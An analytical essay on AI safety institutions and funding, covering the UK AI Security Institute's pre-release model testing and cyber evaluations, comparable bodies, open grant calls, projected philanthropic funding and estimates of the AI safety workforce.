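AISI gets early access to models through agreements with the major developers, which it signed after companies supported the plan at Bletchley Park. Its staff test a model, tell the company what they found, and often test it again after the company tries to fix the problems. They have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. The company gets criticism from people who know more about weapons and espionage than its own staff do, and it can tell customers that a government has examined its product.

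But the agreements give AISI less information than it would like. As of May 2026, the companies did not tell its researchers how they had trained their models. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research does cover some training data, so a small nonprofit may now see information from one company that a government institute cannot.

AISI's access to models also depends on the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could have it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still saw some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's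 GPT-6 Astra before release.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October a minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the American government (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Although short for most kinds of research, such an interruption is long enough for AISI to miss a release entirely, since the institute had published its findings on an earlier Mythos model within a week of that model's announcement.

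Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should develop other strengths, such as helping British companies that test AI and studying ways to verify international agreements. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. AISI already funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project.

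### The Mythos evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders had reason to doubt this, since calling a product dangerously powerful also helps to advertise it. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could check the claim, and it published its results six days later.

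The institute had been tracking such skills since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window, moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text, and then built simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it from start to finish.

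The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. It was more cautious about real targets, because its simulated network was small and weakly defended. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasised that the researchers could not tell whether Mythos could seriously threaten a well-defended system.

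Security experts cited the evaluation widely. The independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, treated it as outside support for Anthropic's claims. He also relayed another writer's conclusion that, because Mythos did better the more computing AISI paid for, defenders may have to spend more on finding their own flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. According to The Decoder, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, published joint guidance on how defenders could prepare for such models and use them.

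This is fairly good evidence of added value. Anthropic would have published its own tests anyway, but a company can't vouch for itself, and few other groups had access to both the model and the simulated networks without having a stake in the result. It is harder to say how many organisations then fixed anything.

AISI's repeated measurements may matter more than any single one. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. A government that wants useful forecasts has to keep paying for tests, because a minister who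 relied on the November figure would have planned for much slower change.

### A test that lasted five hours

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger defences than the network Mythos had beaten, and its designers had not deliberately left any way in. They expected to use it for months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, in 5 hours and 18 minutes and for about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

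Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models lacked the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

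The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings before a speech on 30 November in which he called for clear limits to keep AI under human control. AISI's directors also published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). When AISI released the results the next day, Haigh used them to urge organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and repair flaws within hours. He admitted that only the urgency of this advice was new. Burnham might have given much the same speech without the test, but few nonprofits could have got a result to him before he gave it.

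The effect on OpenAI is less clear. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results came out two weeks after the model went on public sale. OpenAI pointed out that the public version has stricter safeguards, but did not say whether it had changed them because of AISI's findings. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results a minimum and plans to test other companies' models. AISI now needs a harder test, and extra money may not shorten five months of design by much if only a few people know how to build one.

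### A tool that others use

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models. It handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as giving a model its tasks and scoring the answers, so that each new group doesn't have to write its own code for them. Safety institutes in several other countries use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

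Inspect would remain valuable even if AISI lost access to the companies' models, because anyone can keep using the program. If AISI hadn't written Inspect, somebody else would probably have written something similar, but each group might then have used a different program, making results hard to compare.

Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI, often with British help. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. The new institutes spread expertise, but they also compete for the same few experienced people.

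AISI also does other research, including a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. But its best-known results measure dangers rather than reduce them. They help only if a company, a minister or a network administrator acts on them, which AISI can't require.

Outsiders have trouble checking how often that happens, because AISI keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided models before release, the minister answered that the government does not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting. Some secrecy is sensible for an institute that studies weapons, but it means the public has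 to take much of AISI's value on trust, as MIRI's donors did when MIRI stopped publishing.

### The American centre

The United States has a much smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It agreed to work with the British institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government agency for measurements and technical standards. The center expected about $10 million for 2026. Britain's AISI would have nearly five times as much per year even if its £360 million had to last ten years. At $300,000 per person, the figure used for the hypothetical lab, $10 million would pay for about 33 people.

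The centre has still done some of the same work. In 2024 it and AISI tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In 2025 it tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed the best American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the centre didn't need the company's permission. AISI also tests open models, and found that on cyber tasks recent ones match closed models from four to seven months earlier. A lab with little money and no special access can do a good deal of useful work on open models.

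The American centre's mandate gives it a different kind of influence. Voluntary standards can end up in contracts and laws, so American companies have reason to help write them. The centre is also part of the government that has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from the UK agency, and Anthropic at least seems to have complied. Earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

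That power belongs to the government rather than to the centre. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. But it shows that AISI's larger budget gives it little influence when an American official objects. The reverse problem may be just as serious, because a government can insist on reviewing every important model first and still lack the people to do it well. $10 million looks very small if American agencies intend to review models seriously.

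### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, when it founded AISI. The Turing is a useful comparison, though it is not a safety lab, because the same country paid for it and got a very different organisation. In 2014 the government promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute. It left the details to a research council, which chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick as partner universities. The government added AI to the institute's remit in 2017.

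*How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay based on interviews with current and former staff, academics and civil servants, argues that the partnership caused most of the later trouble. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their university posts and often spent no more than two days a week at the institute. One former employee described them as "a set of sole traders". The institute therefore lacked full-time attention and close colleagues, which are the main reasons to found a lab.

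The institute's five founding universities also controlled its money, because they held most of the seats on the board and had vetoes. In 2019 they paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, almost £2 for every pound. Universities that had joined later paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million, under 50p for every pound.

The essay is a little unfair to call this a profit, because the grants paid for research, most of the institute's public money was always meant to reach universities, and the founders may have had the strongest proposals. But UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, agreed that there was a problem when it reviewed the institute in 2024. It found that the governance and leadership structure had to "change fundamentally" and represent more than the founders. It also wanted impartial arrangements that followed best practice for similar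 public investments.

The other main criticism is that the institute missed the most important development in its field. Its published work did not mention language models until early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Senior researchers replied that these models had surprised the whole world. Adrian Smith, then its chief executive, said the institute had briefed officials many times, trained people and taken part in roundtables on the subject.

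The first defence is weak. Few people predicted how good chatbots would become, but British newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and a national institute could at least have been studying such models. Smith's answer lists activities but not what anybody learned from them. A former official cited in the essay made a more concrete complaint: during the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute spent 18 months on an analysis that the official thought a competent team could have finished in one month, and the result came too late to be useful. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the essay is plainly hostile to the institute, so it deserves some caution.

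Money was not the main problem. The institute had spent more than £250 million since its founding and received a new £100 million settlement in 2024. Yet in 2025 it was preparing large redundancies and cutting a quarter of its projects. It has since reorganised to concentrate on fewer, larger projects.

Even by the essay's account, the institute's defence and security programme worked well. It had its own staff, its own research agenda and government agencies that wanted its results. The rest of the institute is a better comparison for the programme than AISI is for the institute, because the programme shared the same parent body and dealt with the same universities. AISI started nine years later, with a narrower task and far more political attention. The programme's success suggests that a clear purpose and a dedicated team matter a great deal, although it may also have attracted better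 people because defence work had its own money and prestige.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced another institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will use AI to detect outbreaks and other biological threats earlier, and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It is a safety lab only in a broad sense, since it will mostly defend people against diseases, including any created with AI's help, and won't make AI systems safer.

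The government has promised £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for the use of its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Credits are worth less than cash. The lab can't use them to hire a virologist, and it can't spend OpenAI's credits on a Google model, even if that model is better. £1 of credit also probably costs the company less than £1 to provide. If the lab can use only £50 million of the credits, they are worth only £50 million to it.

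Of the five questions about a lab's circumstances, the new lab best answers the one about models and computing power. Besides the credits, the two companies have promised it access to their most capable relevant models, and Google DeepMind intends to provide some too. But the American government can delay AISI's access, so it can presumably delay the new lab's as well.

The UK's planned biosecurity lab will be only partly independent. It will be a nonprofit outside any government department, which should let it hire and pay people more freely than AISI can. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a wider British strategy of building AI institutions outside departments. But up to two thirds of the lab's announced support comes from two companies whose models could help somebody make a biological weapon. If the lab found that one of those models was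 unsafe to sell, it would have to criticise a major supporter. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would make the lab less dependent on the companies if donors gave enough to replace their credits.

The announcement gave the lab a mission and two priorities but no research plan, and it named no director or research staff. The government has yet to say who will sit on the lab's scientific advisory committee. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit and operations were still missing. The lab will work with public health and defence laboratories, which gives it experienced partners, but the Turing Institute also had many experienced partners.

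The government also hasn't explained how the lab will test its ideas. The obvious way to test a new detection system is to run it on records from past outbreaks and ordinary years, then measure how much earlier it would have raised the alarm and how many false alarms it would have produced. Vaccines take much longer to test because, although AI can propose a candidate in an afternoon, people still have to make it and try it on volunteers.

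## What the records of open grant calls show

A donor or government that doesn't want to build a lab can hold an open call, which is a public invitation to propose projects, and fund the ones it likes best. AISI does this through its Alignment Project. Some applicants will have ideas the funder never thought of. The number and quality of applications also give some idea of how much good work lacks funding.

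### How a call works

The Alignment Project opened its first round on 30 July 2025 and gave researchers anywhere in the world six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance to alignment, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team and budget are adequate. The timetable gave reviewers one week to judge all the entries. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals.

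Winners receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and AISI checks their final report against what they promised. This protects the taxpayer, but it is awkward for a small nonprofit that has to pay salaries before the money arrives. Milestones also suit a planned experiment much better than the search for a new theory.

A second round of review takes longer but helps a lot when there are many applications. Suppose 800 people apply, 80 of the proposals are good, and reviewers judge four proposals in five correctly. The first round passes 64 good proposals and 144 weak ones. A second round, just as accurate, leaves 51 good and 29 weak. With 300 applicants and the same 80 good proposals, only nine weak ones would pass both rounds. So a funder that attracts more weak applications funds more weak projects, unless its reviewers improve. The second round also helps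 much less if both sets of reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Elon Musk's money and the first call

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute offered $6 million of Musk's $10 million in the first formal call for AI safety research. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and the institute chose 37 projects, or about 12 per cent. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, an average of about $192,000 per project. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some of the planned money never went out.

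The total exceeded $6 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that one of its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then an adviser, and concluded that promising proposals would go unfunded. The extra money funded every proposal the review panel had rated among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's gift. The institute had to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but some applicants wanted only one or two years of funding, which would have left some of the later years' money unused. Besides making the grant, the foundation got many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period. Part of the shortage therefore came from the terms of the gift rather than its size.

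The institute had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy was very impressed with the proposals overall, but its staff found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. The institute was asking for money at the time, which may have made it optimistic.

Some strong applicants from leading institutions had also dropped out between rounds. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so a well-funded professor had little reason to write a long application. Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason the winning projects included rather little deep learning, which soon dominated the field. A call that offers small grants and requires a lot of paperwork can make talent look scarcer than it is.

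Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 is still a clue to what the field lacked, because the organization could have given more but stopped once the strongest proposals had funding. A worldwide call drew only about $7 million of work that met that standard, to be spread over up to three years. This fits the view at the time that AI safety was short of people more than money, although a hurried call on an unfamiliar subject can't have reached everyone who might have done good work.

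### What became of the 2015 projects

Open Philanthropy picked out three winning projects on teaching machines what people value, led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. All three researchers went on to lead safety groups. But they were interested in the subject before the call, so they would probably have stayed in the field anyway.

*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced a $49,310 grant to keep Grace's existing forecasting project going for a year with a part-time researcher. Small grants like this may have a large effect because a project with one part-time researcher may stop without the money, whereas a professor who lost the same amount would still have a salary.

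The call also helped Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher who helped run it, become a grantmaker. He had taken charge of Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants by the time Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed the results. The projects had then been running for a year and a half, too short a time to tell who would stay in the field. There seems to be no published count of how many of the 37 project leaders were still doing safety research five or ten years later. Making one would not be hard, because their names and papers are public.

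Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects, though probably not most, would have found money elsewhere. It didn't consider this a serious problem, because it also wanted academics to see safety as a respectable subject with funding available. A professor who was turned down might never have applied again. Changing how academics see the subject is a sensible aim, but it is even harder to measure than papers.

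### The Alignment Project's first round

Ten years later the response was much larger. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of those shortlisted. About 94 per cent of the rejections therefore came in the first stage, which was based on a short form.

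The money available also grew, from £15 million at the launch to £27 million by February 2026. The initial £15 million was already more than the roughly $12 million that, by Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before the launch. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, but some of the money may be for later rounds.

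OpenAI supplied $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It said that outside teams can try ideas that don't fit any company's plans, and that today's methods may not last. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI also said its money would not affect which projects were chosen and would only let AISI fund more of those it had already vetted. If so, AISI had found good projects that it lacked the money to fund.

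The assurance matters because the grant winners may find faults in OpenAI's products. AISI's rules for the round let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so the projects' independence depends partly on OpenAI's restraint. AISI and the other backers supply most of the money, which helps protect that independence.

In a small field, conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Yoshua Bengio is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and his own LawZero is one of the winners. The board may have had no part in choosing the winners. In 2015, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the director of MIRI, which had applied for money, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's sister organisation. People who know an applicant well can often judge them better than strangers, but they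 may judge too generously.

### Old work under a new name

Researchers can apply for AI safety money by describing their existing work as safety research. The 2015 winners included Manuela Veloso, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people, Thomas Dietterich, who worked on detecting unusual inputs, and Stefano Ermon, who worked on how certain a system should be of its predictions. All of this could help with safety, but ordinary companies also want systems that explain their decisions and indicate when they are uncertain, so much of it might have gone ahead without being called safety research.

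The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this risk deliberately. *The Alignment Project*, its official notice of the call, invites researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and bringing new people into a field means letting some of them start from what they already know.

The three projects that AISI chose to describe in detail differ a good deal in this respect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the existing theory of incentives and information to a new problem, AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will work on a method of training neural networks that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. They want to know whether it makes training more predictable and easier to steer towards safe results, and whether it makes models learn faster and perform better. If it only improves learning and performance, money meant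 for safety will have paid for more capable AI. LawZero already had about $30 million for the plan that includes its project, so the grant probably let it do more of the same work.

Relabelling raises the real price of new research. If 60 grants cost £27 million and a third of them pay for work that would have happened anyway, the funders get 40 new projects at £675,000 each.

Somebody could measure how common this is by comparing what the winners published before and after their grants, much as Myers did for medical researchers. If a professor's new papers resemble the old ones apart from a paragraph about safety in the introduction, the grant bought very little. Enough time has passed to make this comparison for the 2015 winners.

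### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. Applicants started with a 300-word form. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, as much as its technical safety team had granted in all of 2024, and had substantially more available if the proposals were good enough. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, which announced the call, described it as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

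That November the foundation advertised for new grantmakers. The advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, says the team had only three and was having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. It mentions substantial interest from researchers but gives no number of applicants, so the foundation's acceptance rate can't be compared with AISI's.

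Jake Mendel, one of the three, reported that the team's grants would exceed $140 million that year, including grants made outside the call. According to Good Ventures, one grant made through the call gave Redwood Research $1.1 million to work with outside researchers. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) says that the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If he is right, the field could have absorbed much more money. But he was judging his own team's recent grants, in a post meant to attract recruits.

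An earlier prediction supports him a little. Ajeya Cotra (2023) estimated in *New roles on my team* that Open Philanthropy had granted about $25 million for technical safety the year before and could readily double that with more staff. Grants later grew along with the team, although the foundation may have hired more people because it had already decided to spend more.

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals rather than choosing between the ones he has. Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try something bigger, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without him. Theorem has done well with investors, which is not yet evidence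 that it makes AI safer. But its founding suggests that the number of fundable ideas depends partly on how much funders encourage applicants.

A critic who had spoken to the foundation three times replied that most of its grantmakers don't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to fund what experts in those areas recommend. Few of those experts want to give up research, so the critic suggested letting them hand out some of the money part-time. Hiring more grantmakers with the same views wouldn't solve this problem.

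By May 2026 the foundation had closed the call. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the foundation's staff were needed to create new organisations, because important gaps, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, had attracted no good applications. The foundation now looks for such a gap, finds a founder and helps set up the project, even though this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. This favours labs, because the field's largest funder had tried an open call and still found that some of the work it wanted needed a new organisation.

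### What the number of applicants can reveal

| Call | Applications | Projects funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Nearly 300 | 37 | About 12% |
| AISI, systemic safety | More than 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| AISI, Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |

The middle row is a programme, described in AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, that offers grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI. All three rates are well below the roughly 20 per cent at the NIH after its boom ended. They may overstate the shortage of money, because a short application form also attracts people with half-formed ideas, and a team that applies to three funders is counted three times.

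In 2015 an extra $1.2 million was enough for a funder to pay for the strongest proposals. In 2026 vetted projects were still waiting for funding when OpenAI's much larger sum arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same change while advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, then finding plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many had outgrown what the fund could support. Even working well beyond the required hours, he didn't have time to investigate all the promising ones seriously.

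So the supply of decent proposals has probably grown a lot since 2015, and what holds the field back now depends on the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Alignment Project could have used more money. Open Philanthropy had the money in 2025 but not the staff. At half an hour each, ten people could read 800 applications in a 40-hour week, but it is hard to find ten people whose judgment after half an hour is worth having, and most of those who could do it would rather do research. Talent is still short too, since vetting can't help where nobody good has applied.

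### The money expected in 2026 and 2027

Funders expect to give much more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who pays for the field, has these figures for the four largest, many of them guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
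| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |

The total is $1.7 billion, up from $490 million, although some money may be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, would have to give away $125 million for every employee working on safety grants, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving. It will have to either hire quickly or make a few very large grants.

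Far larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November share sale. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 per cent of that in a year would amount to $37 billion.

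Most of it will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But even 5 per cent would give AI safety another $1.85 billion a year, enough to double what the four largest funders expect to give in 2026.

All this depends on share prices. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted cited Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Such a fall in value would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Another comment was that safety funding might then matter much less. That seems right if AI progress had stalled, but not if investors had overpaid.

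Coefficient Giving is making bigger grants with fewer approvals. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it wants strong organisations to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. Its staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Project Tailwind, its new kind of open call, offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

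It can also move very fast. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start a safety institute 12 days after first talking to him, whereas the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from opening its call to announcing the winners. Tsimerman hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 people by September 2027. His Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is excellent evidence that he can do mathematics and will attract other good mathematicians, but much weaker evidence that he can choose useful safety problems for up to 100 people, which is hard to assess in 12 days.

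The OpenAI Foundation's broader list includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as model safety. Macroscopic is interested in misuse and in how AI systems might cooperate with each other. A donor can spend a lot under headings like these without paying for much of the alignment research that Resolution or Redwood does.

### The applicants nobody follows

Funders keep in touch with their grantees but seldom with the applicants they reject. The Future of Life Institute required its grantees to report once a year, and AISI requires its grantees to report on milestones to get paid, so both funders will learn a lot about what their grants produced. To estimate what the grants added, they would also need to find out what the rejected applicants went on to do, as Jacob and Lefgren did for applicants the NIH rejected.

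AISI could start with the 41 shortlisted applicants it did not fund. If 80 per cent of the funded teams and 60 per cent of the unfunded ones were still working on alignment after three years, the 20-point gap would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance, which would typically shift the difference by about nine percentage points either way in groups this small. Combining several rounds would give a clearer result, particularly if the panel's scores were available to identify the teams that narrowly won or lost.

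A more reliable method would be to draw lots among the proposals that reviewers can't rank against each other. The funder would lose little, since the reviewers have no good reason to prefer one of these proposals to another, and the winners and losers would differ only by luck. The funder could then follow both groups, mostly through public information such as papers and job titles. It would learn how many of the people it rejected found the money elsewhere, and how many gave up on AI safety.

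## What headcounts, training follow-ups and surveys show

Few funders follow the applicants they reject, but the people who work on AI safety can be counted. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, he put the numbers at about 600 and 500, so by his figures the field had almost tripled in three years.

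### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find safety organisations. He then read their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each one worked on safety. He ended up with about 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

Readers soon found mistakes. He had credited the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 researchers, but someone who worked there counted about 18. He had listed one research group twice and left out most Chinese groups. But he had also counted 25 people at a Cambridge institute where, a staff member said, only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

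The omissions are probably larger than the overcounts. The data leave out a professor who studies how to make language models reliable but doesn't call it AI safety, and a company engineer who works on safety two days a week. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. Unless almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, the true total must be well above 1,100. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page on the field's capacity, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" once company and university researchers are included.

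Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. The nearest thing is a rough estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That could still be a few hundred people, whereas McAleese counted only 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined.

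His growth rates are less reliable than his totals. He calculated that technical staff had grown by 21 per cent a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. In his data, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. His rate therefore leaves out any growth from existing organisations hiring more people. Comparing his 2022 and 2025 totals overstates growth, because the second list includes organisations he had missed the first time. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the latest count might need to rise by another 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

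### People and money since 2017

Funding has grown even faster than headcount. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave about $9 million in 2017 and that Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025, though Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the number of people working full time on AI risk rose from a few dozen to more than a thousand over the same eight years. Funding thus grew about 44-fold and headcount about 30-fold.

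Estimates of elasticity depend heavily on the period chosen. The numbers above give an *e* of about 9, which would mean that the field could hire nearly as many people as it liked with hardly any rise in pay. Over a shorter period, Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety rose 5.6-fold, from about $25 million in 2022 to more than $140 million in 2025, while McAleese's count of technical researchers only doubled. That gives an *e* of about 0.7, which suggests that researchers are very scarce.

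Neither number is a real estimate of *e*. The formula assumes that people join only because pay rises, but many joined because ChatGPT and its successors convinced them that the problem was urgent. Grants also pay for computing power and for work in later years. More than a fifth of the people McAleese counted work for AI companies or governments, so donors don't pay them. The figures do rule out the possibility that the number of safety researchers stayed fixed and they simply got richer, but they can't show how many newcomers came because of the money.

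### What happens to people who go through MATS

Training programmes can follow up with past participants to find out what they did next. The largest is MATS, which brings newcomers to Berkeley or London for about three months to do research under an experienced mentor. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021.

Getting into MATS has become much harder. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, said in the comments on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that it accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, according to MATS (2026). MATS is also moving from two cohorts a year to three.

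Kidd reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded a safety organisation or team, such as Apollo Research or Timaeus.

"Work on AI safety" can include independent research as well as jobs and internships. In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46 per cent of the total. Of these, 78 per cent were working in alignment. That includes 49 per cent who had a job or internship and 29 per cent who were doing independent research, often on short grants. People whose careers went well are more likely to answer. If everybody who didn't reply had left the field, the share of all alumni in alignment would be 36 per cent, and if they had all stayed it would be 90 per cent. The true share is probably much closer to 90 per cent, but the survey alone can't establish that.

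MATS also followed participants who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had not found a job. In later MATS career data, about eight alumni worked on safety for every one who worked on making AI more powerful. If 80 per cent of alumni are in safety, roughly 10 per cent are working on making AI more powerful.

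### What they would have done otherwise

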